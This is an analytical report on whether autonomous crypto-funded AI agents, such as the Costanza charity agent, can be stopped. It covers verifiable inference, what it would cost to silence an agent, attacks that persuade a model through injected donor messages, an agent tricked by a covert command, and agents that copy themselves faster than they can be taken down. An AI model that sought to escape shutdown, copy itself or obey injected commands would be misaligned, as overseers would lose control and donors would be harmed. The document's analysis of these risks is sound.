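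If the builder freezes the list at deployment, the contract will reject any host who installs the next security update, because his machine will report a version that isn't on the list. Hosts who skip the update will still pass, including an attacker who keeps the old version because he knows its flaw. After some years, the only machines that can pass may be obsolete ones with published security flaws. Once those break down, nobody can satisfy the contract and the money is stuck. The treasury needs 38 years to spend a million dollars, and no server chip is likely to last that long.

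Anyone who can edit the firmware list can stop the agent by removing every version. They can also add a version with a flaw they know how to exploit, and then forge answers. Maintaining the list sounds routine, but it gives them power close to that of a key holder.

The contract could instead accept whatever the chip maker currently signs as up to date. This keeps honest machines working, but it lets Intel or AMD decide which machines the contract accepts. Either company can withdraw support for a type of chip, as Intel did when it closed an older attestation service in April 2025. The least bad option is probably to have a group decide, with a waiting period before each change. The waiting period gives other people time to object to a malicious addition, but it also delays urgent removals, so the contract keeps accepting machines known to be unsafe until the period ends.

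### Cryptographic proofs

A succinct proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The prover runs the model, records the intermediate results and converts them into a mathematical argument that each step followed from the one before. The verifier checks the argument against the commitment to the model, the prompt and the answer, which takes far less computation than running the model. A forger would have to break the cryptography or find a mistake in the verifier's code.

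Until recently, proving this took too much computation for large models. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, traces a figure that still circulates, 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, to a 2025 preprint that used a single processor core and described no experimental set-up. At that speed, a proof for 4,096 tokens would take a week. Sable proves the same number of tokens in 92.5 seconds for a model four times as large, though it uses a graphics chip rather than a single core.

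| System | Model | Tokens in the run | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One batch of 24 prompts, 1,024 each | One H100 | 223 seconds |

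The times come from Solberg. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its model is by far the largest of these, although each token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

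Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary serving. Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times the chip time of Sable's own engine. This hardly matters for the grant agent, because Sable can handle 16,384 tokens for 28 cents, or less than 15 dollars a year at one decision a week. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too short for the agent's 5,000 tokens of applications.

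Getting the proof into a contract is harder. FlashProve's proof for one request is about 18.8 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Ethereum charges 40 gas per non-zero byte for transactions that are mostly data, so delivering the proof alone would use about 750 million gas, more than twelve full blocks can hold. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is over seven times as large.

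The standard remedy is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, much smaller proof that a verifier accepted the first one, and the contract checks only the second. Solberg has built one component of such a layer for Sable, and the rest doesn't exist yet. Proof systems for smaller models are further along. Allen and colleagues describe EZKL, a tool whose proofs Ethereum contracts can check, and a lender that uses it for credit scores. They also describe a payment demo that puts only a fingerprint of the proof on the chain, so an auditor can check the proof later but the contract doesn't check it.

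Until somebody finishes the recursive layer, a contract that relies on proof that a large model made a decision needs people outside the chain to check the proof and report the result. Those people would have the same power over the agent as any other group of signers.

FlashProve hides the model's parameters, so a company could in principle prove which hosted model answered without revealing them. The agent would still need the company to produce the proof, and Anthropic has announced no such feature for Claude.

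Proofs also change the model somewhat. They work on whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses rounded fractions, so the prover must run an integer version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. On a broad knowledge test, the integer version scored 81.8 percent and the original 83.2 percent. That loss is tolerable for grants, but donors who want to know how the agent will decide should test the integer version.

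Faster methods check only a random sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and the verifier needs about 12, whereas a full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. Allen and colleagues explain that this approach reliably catches a provider who secretly uses a different model. Catching someone who fabricates the whole record is harder, and research on it continues.

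Song's system also samples, and with its default settings a provider can replace just under half of the words in an answer and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model throughout, and they may suit that purpose. But a thief stealing from the grant treasury only needs to change the applicant's number, which may be a single token.

### Answers that stand unless somebody objects

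Other designs require a proof only if there's a dispute. As in the deposit scheme from the ethresear.ch thread, a stranger posts the model's answer with a deposit, called a bond, and the contract pays after a waiting period unless somebody objects. An objector posts a different answer with their own bond, and the contract then has to determine which answer the model gave.

Allen and colleagues describe how the contract can settle the dispute with little computation. Each side has recorded a fingerprint of its computer's memory after every step of the computation. The contract asks both for the fingerprint at the halfway point. If the two match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The contract keeps halving until it reaches a single step where the sides agree on the memory before it but not after. It then runs that step itself, and whoever was wrong loses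 the bond.

Running a 32-billion-parameter model over 5,000 tokens takes about 1.6×10^14 multiplications. A dispute that halves the contested computation each round would take 48 rounds to narrow it to a single multiplication. If each side had an hour for every reply, the dispute could last four days, which could still be workable for a weekly grant.

Updating the fingerprint after every step makes running a large model far too slow, so newer designs use bigger steps. One design, Verde, splits the work into operations such as multiplying two large matrices. A smart contract can't carry out a step that big, so Verde needs a referee outside the chain. Song reports that the software Verde uses to make results repeatable slows inference on one chip by 58 to 98 percent.

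These designs put no fixed limit on the model's size, but every challenger has to be able to run it, which excludes hosted models. They also need at least one honest challenger who is paying attention. Say that somebody checks a given answer with probability q and that a forger stands to gain 500 dollars. Forging doesn't pay if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

q × bond > (1 − q) × 500 dollars

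If somebody checks one answer in ten, the bond has to be more than 4,500 dollars. If they check one in a hundred, it has to be more than 49,500 dollars, and few people would lock up that much to run a small grant programme. An agent that can move a million dollars in one transaction would need a bond of 9 million dollars even if one answer in ten is checked.

Checking is also tedious and pays only when somebody cheats, so after two years without cheating, the challengers may have stopped. The grant treasury has less of this problem than most, because a forged answer from one maintainer hurts the other 39, and rerunning a small model costs each of them less than a cent in electricity. They also need to be able to submit objections to the chain during the waiting period. On a secondary chain, a forged answer can get through if the sequencer leaves out their objections for longer than that period.

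### Letting the chain's nodes run the model

The remaining method is to have the chain's nodes run the model themselves and compare answers. This requires neither a bond nor trust in a chip maker. Ethereum can't do this with a large model, since every node would have to run it.

The Internet Computer, a chain developed by the DFINITY Foundation, gets closer. It divides its nodes into groups, many with 13 members, and only one group runs a given program. A group of 13 gives correct results as long as at most four members are faulty or dishonest. Running a program on 13 nodes takes 13 times as much computation as a single run, instead of thousands of times as much.

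A program there can execute about 40 billion instructions per call. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiply-adds per token, so even at one instruction per multiply-add, a call would cover about five tokens. Reading 5,000 tokens of grant applications would take about 1,000 calls. Developers have used the chain to classify images with small neural networks and to run language models with around half a billion parameters, but those models aren't good enough to judge software projects.

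For bigger models, DFINITY launched a service in 2025 that sends a program's prompt to off-chain machines called AI workers. DFINITY ran the workers at launch, and the first models included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The nodes agree on what a worker replied, but they don't repeat the inference. An agent that uses the service relies on the worker's operator much as it would on any other model company.

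Programs on the chain can also contact websites, including hosted models. Normally every node in the group sends the request and the nodes compare replies. That works well for yesterday's exchange rate but badly for a language model, which may word its answer differently each time. A program can let one node make the call instead, but that node could make up the reply. "Runs on the Internet Computer" can therefore describe anything from a small model that 13 machines check to an ordinary call to OpenAI.

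Even when a model runs entirely on the chain, holders of the chain's governance token can vote to change the software on the chain's nodes.

### Running the model until the answer suits

None of these methods determines which of several genuine answers the contract should receive. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose the person running the model is also one of the applicants, and the model would choose him in one run out of ten. If he runs it 22 times, he has a 90 percent chance of being chosen at least once, and he can then submit that answer and discard the others.

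An operator can rerun a model until it gives the answer he wants, then submit only that answer. The model did produce it, so an attestation or proof of it is valid. He doesn't have to prove the runs he discards, which keeps the expense of cheating low. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because its owner can keep restarting the program.

The seed therefore has to come from someone other than the operator. Sable's definition requires this, and its proof covers the random choices that follow from the seed. Song says FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against a provider who tries many values of its own random number. The grant contract could take its seed from the chain after the applications close and before anyone runs the model. It could also require the model to always pick the most likely word, which would need no seed.

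### Getting the same answer twice

Even with a fixed seed, or no randomness at all, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps only whole numbers, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1, and then 101. A model does billions of such additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

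The order varies mainly with the number of requests a server processes together, as Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed in September 2025 and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. A server sums the numbers in one order when it's busy and in another when it's quiet. An operator could also exploit this by sending other requests alongside the grant applications until the answer changed. Where a contract settles disputes by rerunning the model, an honest operator could lose the bond because of a rounding difference.

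Engineers have made quick progress toward reproducible model output. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have modes meant to give the same result regardless of how requests are batched. *Vosti* (2026) tested both, still found mismatches when the server split a long prompt differently or reused earlier work, and presents a system built to avoid them. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text in the normal way, replays it under fixed conditions and rolls back any word that comes out differently.

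Two simpler designs always give the chip work of the same shape. With three models, *CoRun* (2026) got identical results for 32 prompts whether it ran each alone or in a batch of 32, though it generated at most eight tokens per prompt. *BlockLock* (2026) reproduced its outputs exactly on each of three types of chip.

That is enough for a company whose servers are all alike. Strangers will have different machines, and a result that can be repeated on one type of chip may not match the result on another. Integer arithmetic solves the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. Verde's software controls the order of operations so that different chips produce the same result. Allen and colleagues describe TAO, a design that accepts small differences within limits measured for each operation. This tolerance helps honest operators, but it may leave a dishonest operator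 some room to choose between applicants who are nearly tied.

The operator can also withhold the model's answer, for example if it picks the ninth applicant and he wanted the fourth. If the contract draws a new seed for the next attempt, withholding the answer gives him another chance at the result he wants. If the contract keeps the same seed and applications until somebody submits an answer, he only causes a delay, because the next person to run the model will also get the ninth applicant.

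## Costanza: a contract that pays strangers to run its model

Costanza is an AI agent that gives money to charity and has no machine of its own. Once a day, its contract offers to pay whoever will run its model and prove they did. Andrew Russell built it in a couple of months and launched it in early May 2026. He wrote in *Costanza*, posted under the name aruss on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that the agent has no operator and that "not even I can turn him off". No other published agent comes as close to having no single operator.

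The agent is jokingly named after George Costanza, a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who invents a charity called the Human Fund. The agent's website is also called the Human Fund.

### One 24-hour cycle

1. The contract offers a bounty from its treasury for one run of the model.
2. Strangers bid for the job in a reverse auction, in which the lowest price wins. The winner has to put down a bond.
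3. The winner runs Hermes 4 70B, an open-weight model from Nous Research, in an Intel enclave connected to an Nvidia chip that also protects its data.
4. The model chooses one action from a short list: donate, invest, change the commission for referrals, or do nothing.
5. The winner sends the answer to the contract with an attestation, and the contract checks it.
6. The contract carries out the action and pays the winner. A winner who delivers nothing loses the bond, and the agent makes no decision in that cycle.

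The auction reveals what a run costs without an oracle for chip rental prices. This works well with several bidders, because anyone who asks too much loses to a lower bid. But a lone bidder can ask for as much as the contract allows.

Anyone with a suitable machine can take part. The Ritual Foundation describes its own chain as stricter, accepting results only from machines already registered. Both designs rely on attestation instead of comparing answers from several machines.

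Costanza is expensive to run because it starts a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented data-centre chip for each decision. At an assumed 5 dollars per run, daily decisions would cost 1,825 dollars a year. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) describes build or die, a platform whose agents pay for their own models. It reports that the platform's eight highest-spending public agents had spent 51.73 dollars over 3,268 cycles, or about 1.6 cents per cycle. That is roughly a three-hundredth of the assumed cost of a Costanza run.

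### What it would cost to silence the agent

Somebody who wants to stop Costanza's model from running can win the auction and then do nothing. They don't need a chip or an enclave, so they can undercut bidders who have to pay to run the model. The bond makes this expensive, and it grows with each consecutive miss.

If the first bond is B and each miss raises the next one by 10 percent, n misses in a row cost:

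B + 1.1B + 1.1²B + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹B = B × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

The last column below assumes a first bond of 10 dollars, purely as an illustration.

| Days of silence | Last bond lost | Total lost | Total if B is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8B | 9.5B | $95 |
| 30 | 15.9B | 164B | $1,645 |
| 60 | 277B | 3,035B | $30,348 |
| 90 | 4,830B | 53,120B | about $531,000 |

Silencing the agent for a week would be cheap, but doing so for three months would be extremely expensive. The total assumes that the attacker wins every auction, which isn't certain. A supporter could bid zero and pay for the run themselves, and if the attacker also bid zero, the contract would need a rule for breaking the tie.

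Without a maximum bond, no one could afford a full year of silence. With a maximum of 10B, the bond would stop rising after 25 misses, and each further day would cost the attacker 10B. The year would then cost about 3,500B, or 35,000 dollars in the illustration.

The attacker can also keep the bond from growing large. If a single delivered answer returns the bond to B, they can block six days, let the seventh through and start again. That costs 7.7B a week, or about 4,000 dollars a year if B is 10 dollars. The agent would keep running but make 52 decisions a year instead of 365. For a charity that gives away a fixed share of its money with each decision, this might be almost as bad as making none.

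A winner who dislikes a decision can withhold it by forfeiting one bond, and the model may choose differently in the next cycle.

If lost bonds go to the treasury, the attacker pays for the agent's later cycles. In the illustration, the 1,645 dollars the attacker loses by silencing the agent for a month would buy 329 runs at 5 dollars each.

Honest bidders can lose the bond through bad luck, so a larger bond raises the bounty they need to break even. Suppose that a run costs 5 dollars and an honest bidder fails to deliver 2 percent of the time. With a bond of 10 dollars, the bidder needs a bounty of about 5.30 dollars to break even. After 30 misses, the next bond is about 174 dollars and the break-even bounty is 8.70 dollars. After 90 misses, the next bond is about 53,000 dollars and the break-even bounty is almost 1,090 dollars.

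The rule that makes a long attack expensive can also make it hard to restart the agent afterwards. If cycles with no bidder count as misses, the bond could climb for months without any attacker. A ceiling on the bond would keep revival affordable but also limit the cost of a long attack, and there may be no setting of the rule that handles both well.

Costanza probably doesn't need a large bond, because hardly anyone gains from delaying a donation by a day. An agent with a loan to repay would need a larger one. If missing one payment would let a lender take 100,000 dollars of the agent's collateral, the lender would willingly lose a bond of 10 dollars, or of 10,000, to cause the miss. Russell suggests that the same mechanisms could run agents that "do anything", including hiring people and deploying their own contracts. They could, but the bond would have to match what a missed day is worth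 to whoever would gain most from it, and honest strangers would have to put down the same amount.

### Silence by persuasion

An attacker might not have to win the auction to influence the model, because anyone who donates to Costanza can send it a message. A message might lead the model to do nothing, or to give to the sender's favourite charity, and the attestation would still be genuine.

This attack costs one donation per attempt and requires no bond. The model may ignore the message, but an attacker can test messages first on their own copy of Hermes 4.

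Russell's safeguard against this is the short list of actions. Even if a message fools the model, he writes, the worst result is that the agent "donates suboptimally". That's mostly right, and the list is a sensible safeguard, but the model can also invest badly or raise the referral commission to benefit people who bring in donors. A message could also lead the model to do nothing, which for donors who expected regular gifts would be about as bad as the model not running.

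### What the design removes

Costanza does not depend on several of the parties that can stop other agents. Its model is open-weight, so it needs no model provider, and its contract acts on attested answers, so it needs no signing company or secret key. Any bidder with suitable hardware can run Costanza's next cycle, whereas TEE_HEE, Nous Research's agent, depended on a single machine.

It is less clear that the design removes Russell. If he is the only bidder, he could stop the agent by not bidding, and it would stay inactive until somebody else set up the software and rented the hardware. His claim that he can't turn Costanza off holds only if at least one other person is ready to run it and finds it worthwhile.

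The launch post does not give the number of bidders. The chain records each bid, so the useful figure is how many cycles someone other than Russell has completed. That is hard to establish from the chain alone, because one person can bid from several accounts.

Russell says the agent still needs money, willing bidders, current attestation data from Intel, and a machine configuration that the contract accepts.

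### Money and bidders

Costanza's income comes mainly from donations and investment returns. At 5 dollars a run, an endowment of 36,500 dollars earning 5 percent a year would cover its computing indefinitely but leave nothing to give away. If donations stop, every gift to charity shortens the time it can keep paying for decisions. An agent maximizing its lifespan would give very little, which is presumably not what its donors want.

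Earning money by working seems no easier. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding proposal by a developer in Poland, describes an agent that was given 21.50 dollars in tokens and told to cover its own costs. It made 50 submissions for bounties posted online and won first place twice, once against 128 people. After a month it had earned 1.11 dollars, while its server cost about 10 dollars a day. This is only one agent, but it did good work and still found almost nobody willing to pay for it.

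Bidders need to be paid, but payment may not be enough to attract them. They have to notice the auction, and setting up an enclave with a protected graphics chip takes an evening or more of skilled work. Few people would do that for a profit of a dollar a day. The likely bidders are enthusiasts, who tend to lose interest. A larger bounty could attract professionals, but it would empty the treasury sooner.

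### Intel's data

Intel publishes signed files listing which chips and firmware it considers up to date. The files expire, usually after about a month, so somebody has to keep copying new ones onto the chain.

Companies provide this copying as a service. One of them, Automata Network, argues in its design document, *Lightpaper v2*, that enclaves can support autonomous systems on a public blockchain if the blockchain has a robust and decentralised way to check attestations. Intel's signature shows that a file is genuine, so a contract can accept the file from anyone and the copying needn't depend on one company.

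But only Intel can produce the signature. If Intel stopped supporting this generation of chips, a contract that requires current data would reject every run once the last file expired.

### One approved configuration

At launch, Costanza's contract accepted only one machine configuration, on Google Cloud. Different strangers can win the job on different days, so Costanza doesn't depend on any one customer's account, but they all have to rent from Google. Google could stop Costanza by withdrawing that type of machine, and a chip shortage could stop it for a few days.

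Google could also end the agent unintentionally. It supplies the firmware that starts these virtual machines, and the attestation includes a measurement of that firmware, so a routine update would shut out new machines, as it would under any frozen firmware list. Russell acknowledges that such an update could end Costanza. This could happen even while the agent still had its money, model and bidders.

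The remedy is to let somebody approve new configurations, and this is where Russell's claim about himself is easiest to test. The code is public, so a donor can look up which account, if any, may change the list:

- If Russell can remove the only approved configuration, he can turn the agent off, whatever the launch post promises.
- If nobody can change the list, he can't turn it off, but neither can he save it when Google updates its firmware.
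- If he can add configurations but not remove them, he can keep the agent running and can't directly end it. But he could approve a program that contains no model and always answers "do nothing". It would need no expensive chip, so he could outbid everyone who was running the real one.

The third arrangement would make his statement literally true while leaving him much of his control. A reasonable compromise would be to approve machines from several cloud companies and then give up the power to change the list. This would postpone the problem, perhaps by years, because the agent would last until every approved configuration was obsolete.

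### What Base adds

Costanza runs on Base, a secondary chain whose appeal is its low fees. The crypto company Coinbase launched Base and runs its sequencer. If checking an attestation takes 5 million gas, each check would cost 0.005 ether at a fee of one billionth of an ether per unit of gas, or 15 dollars with ether at 3,000 dollars. At a hundredth of that fee, which is realistic for Base, the check would cost 15 cents. On the main Ethereum chain, the check could easily cost more than running the model.

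In exchange, the agent depends on Coinbase. The daily timetable makes this dependence worse than the weekly grant treasury's. An answer sent by forced inclusion can take about half a day to arrive, which is too late if winners have only a few hours to deliver.

A sequencer that ignored the winner's transaction would keep the agent from acting that day, and the honest winner would lose the bond. After a few such losses, sensible bidders would stop bidding. Coinbase has no obvious reason to do this to a small charity, but it could do so without paying for a bond.

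An accident could have the same result on a smaller scale. In August 2025 Base produced no blocks for 33 minutes. A winner who was waiting until the last half-hour to deliver would lose their bond in an outage like that.

### Whether a sleeping agent is unstoppable

Russell says the agent merely sleeps if it runs out of money or bidders. The contract stays on the chain with its balance and its record of past actions, and it can resume as soon as somebody pays for a run and somebody else carries it out. In build or die, by contrast, an agent that can't cover its costs is said to "die".

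An ordinary agent on one server may lose its memory, key or program if the server bill goes unpaid. Costanza's contract needs no secret key and its model is a public file, so a stranger who finds the contract five years later, with the treasury empty, might be able to restart it with a small donation and a rented machine. Anyone who wants the agent gone for good would have to prevent every future donor and bidder from trying.

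Still, the argument shows that people can revive the agent, which doesn't support the claim that nobody can stop it. A program on a laptop with good backups is very easy to revive, but its owner can halt it by closing the lid. If sleeping doesn't count as stopping, then that program is unstoppable too, and so is nearly any software that somebody has saved.

An agent that sleeps until October can't help a charity that needed a donation in March. The agent can't wake itself, either. While it is asleep, it can't advertise for bidders, ask for donations or raise its offer, unless the contract does so under a rule Russell wrote in advance.

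How deep the sleep is depends on what caused it:

| Cause of the silence | Who can end it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty treasury | Anyone | Donate enough for a bounty |
| No bidders | Anyone with a suitable machine | Run the model, perhaps at a loss |
| An attacker keeps winning | The attacker, or a rival bidder | Stop, or win the auction and deliver |
| Intel's files have expired | Anyone, while Intel still signs new ones | Post a current copy |
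| Google has changed its firmware | Whoever can approve a configuration, if anyone can | Add a new one |
| Base has closed | Whoever can restart the chain | Restore it with the contract's records |

Russell applies "sleep" to the first two rows, and it describes them fairly. It could be misleading for the firmware row. If nobody can change the list, neither donations nor willing bidders will bring the agent back, even though its balance would look the same as on the last day it worked.

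## Whether an agent with money can replace what it loses

Costanza can't change hosts because its contract accepts only one kind of machine. Most agents have no such restriction, so if one host refuses them, they can rent from another. They can often change model providers too. Showing that each supplier can refuse an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent can be stopped, because it may have the money to buy the same thing elsewhere.

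Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, raise this objection, arguing that an agent can spread its work over several hosts and countries and that a crypto wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor. They conclude that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". Dean Ball goes further in Hyperdimensional. He considers agents that pay for their own computing inevitable and doesn't think any regulation can prevent them. In Bankless' podcast *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi gave a legal version of the objection: "You can't throw an AI agent in jail."

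Qureshi is right that a government can't jail an agent, but it can order a company to withdraw the model the agent runs on. In June the US government took Fable 5 away from every customer by sending an order to Anthropic. His argument works only for an agent that can find suppliers that such orders can't reach.

### What a switch requires

An agent that loses a supplier can carry on only if all of these are true:

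1. Somebody else offers a good enough substitute.
2. That supplier accepts the agent's money and will deal with an agent.
3. The agent, or a program acting for it, notices the loss.
4. Something that is still running can make the switch.
5. The agent's memory and its authority over the money survive.

Substitutes are plentiful for servers and open-weight models, but money alone can't buy a second source of Claude or of Intel's signatures.

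Paying has become much easier. Under x402, a payment standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a website responds to a request with a price, the agent's wallet pays in dollar-pegged tokens, and the site delivers, all without an account or API key. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base chain by September 2026. Model inference was the largest category, so some suppliers are willing to sell judgment to a buyer with only a wallet.

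But the grant agent couldn't spend its treasury in this market. The contract pays only the forty maintainers, so none of the million dollars could go to a new host, and the agent's running costs have to come from another wallet. The builder could have let the contract pay any supplier the agent chose, but then a thief with the key could have named himself as a supplier.

An agent that can spend money to replace what it loses can also lose that money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody 100 dollars but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker ether worth 100,000 dollars after the attacker covertly gave it a command.

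Noticing a loss is simple when a supplier returns an error, but much harder when the supplier keeps answering with a weaker model.

An agent that has lost its model can only follow a rule somebody wrote beforehand, such as trying the next model on a list, and an agent that has lost its only host can't follow any rule.

### After the only host goes dark

Suppose an agent has 10,000 dollars in its wallet and its only host closes its account. Several companies would rent it another server for 10 dollars a day, but the program that would have chosen one and signed the payment was on the old server.

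With a week's notice, the same agent could have moved to another host. A warning would have helped it more than a larger balance, since money is no use once the server is off. Hosts tend to give notice when they close a product, but much less often when they suspect abuse.

A second program on another host could detect that the agent had stopped responding and pay for a replacement, if it had a recent copy of the agent's memory and access to the money. It would also need a way to tell whether the agent had stopped running or only lost its connection.

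### How long the money lasts

Every substitute has to be paid for. If an agent spends more than it earns, then:

survival time = reserves ÷ (daily spending − daily income)

For an example with 2026 prices, take the server cost of 10 dollars a day from the Manifund proposal. For inference, take the 30 dollars a day reported by samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post in which an AI agent sets out its own accounts. That agent earned 50 dollars in 79 days, or about 63 cents a day. With 10,000 dollars in reserve, an agent with these costs and earnings would last:

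10,000 ÷ (10 + 30 − 0.63) ≈ 254 days

Inference can cost much more. Seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) used about $2,800 of inference in three days, or about $133 per agent per day.

| Case | Net spending per day | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent above | $39.37 | 254 days |
| With a second server as a spare | $49.37 | 203 days |
| With inference at $133 a day | $142.37 | 70 days |
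| With all costs a tenth as high | $3.37 | About 8 years |
| With income of $40 a day | $0 | No limit from money |

The spare server makes the agent less vulnerable to a host failing, but its daily cost means the agent runs out of money 51 days sooner if no host ever fails.

Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to make Muse, its personal agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*. Cheaper computing would help an agent relying on savings, but it might do less for one relying on earnings, because its competitors' costs would fall too. Ball expects agents to bid down the price of online gig work until it pays for little more than the computing they need to keep running.

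### What agents have earned

Agents have raised money from speculators, donors and customers. Speculators buy an agent's coin hoping to resell it at a higher price, and may not want anything the agent makes. Donors may want the agent to exist, but they can lose interest. Only sales to customers show that an agent does work other people will pay for.

Spore.fun is the best-documented case of funding by speculation. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched it on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in evolution, and Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for several months in *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued a meme coin, promoted it on X and was meant to pay for its enclave from the proceeds. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that failed to reach that target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself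 down.

The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. On 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive. Its wallet held $114,072, enough to last almost eight years at $40 a day if it could spend the money at face value. If much of the balance was in its own coin, selling would have pushed the price down.

People helped the agents considerably. Automated traders bought up new coins the moment they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and the developers had to write two rounds of defences. Hu and Rong note that the developers also had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents*, the same two researchers later claim that even the original developers can't terminate a running agent, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier account. Perhaps the developers had removed the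 switch by then.

One survivor out of 14, with developers on call, is weak evidence that agents can support themselves. The second generation also launched in a favourable market, which one interviewee remembered as "so hot". Truth Terminal got rich in a similar market, from a meme coin and 50,000 dollars in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

Agents that looked for customers have done far worse. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave an agent a working phone app, 350 dollars and 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs later gave seven agents 300 dollars and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The only revenue was five dollars that one agent had paid itself.

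| Test | Agents | Time | Earned from work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, phone app | 1 | 24 hours | $0 | $447 |
| Bottleneck Labs, new businesses | 7 | 72 hours | $0 | $3,160 |
| Manifund | 1 | A month | $1.11 | $300 |
| samiopenlife | 1 | 79 days | $50 | $2,370 |

Together, the ten agents earned 51.11 dollars and cost about 6,300, which is less than a cent earned for every dollar spent.

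Three days is very little time to start a business, and most human founders would have earned nothing either. The two longer tests involve only one agent each, and the 79-day accounts come from an agent that was asking its readers for money. Profitable agents may also have good reasons not to disclose their earnings. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week. That is about 29 dollars a day, almost enough to pay for the inference in the worked example, but they don't report the agent's costs.

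The market for services sold to agents also looks tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* lists 96,056 services with measured use. At list prices, their calls in the 30 days to 2 December 2026 were worth 74,931 dollars, or about 78 cents per service. A server at 10 dollars a day costs 300 dollars over the same period, so all of that money would have paid for one server each for only 249 services. Many of the sellers are probably ordinary companies rather than agents.

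Better models may change this. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent in less than a year, with Fable 5 scoring highest. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to 150 dollars per project. With a 15.8 percent success rate, an agent that spent the full 150 dollars on every project and got paid only for acceptable work would spend about 950 dollars per paid project.

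The index also starts with a client who has already ordered the work, whereas finding a client was the main difficulty in the other tests. Manifund's agent won contests but sold nothing, so a more capable model might produce better work and still find no buyers.

### Four levels of independence

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026), Qu and colleagues argue that agents may soon be able to sustain themselves without human involvement, so people should study the risks now. They define such an agent by four properties: it acts without human oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, persists by moving or copying itself, and adapts when conditions change. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

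| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on resources that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws access |
| 2 | Earn at least as much as it spends | Its one host shuts it down |
| 3 | Start copies faster than others shut them down | Conditions change and the copies can't adapt |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code as well | According to the paper, no single organisation |

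The agents in the business tests never reached the second level, because none covered its costs. Spore.fun's agents made copies and raised money, but their only source of income depended on a trend. Qu and colleagues criticise most existing projects of this kind for the same reason.

Level three requires λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that copies start faster than they are shut down. An agent that starts five copies a week and loses three has 40 more after 20 weeks. But at 40 dollars a day each, those 40 copies cost 1,600 dollars a day, so reserves of 10,000 dollars would last about six days. Copying therefore makes an agent safer only if the copies can cover these costs.

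Comparing the two rates also works only if people shut down copies one at a time, but a model provider can stop all 40 at once if they share an account. The copies may share a wallet too. Qu and colleagues think developers will probably prefer arrangements that send them some of the income, at least early on. One such arrangement is a shared wallet, which the developer can empty.

The paper acknowledges that although agents do many isolated tasks well, there is little evidence that they can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Small errors build up over long jobs, and agents that modify themselves can break things that used to work. The field also lacks good tests that measure revenue and costs together. The paper says that scaling up the models won't solve all of these problems, and it accepts that the economic difficulty helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists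 yet.

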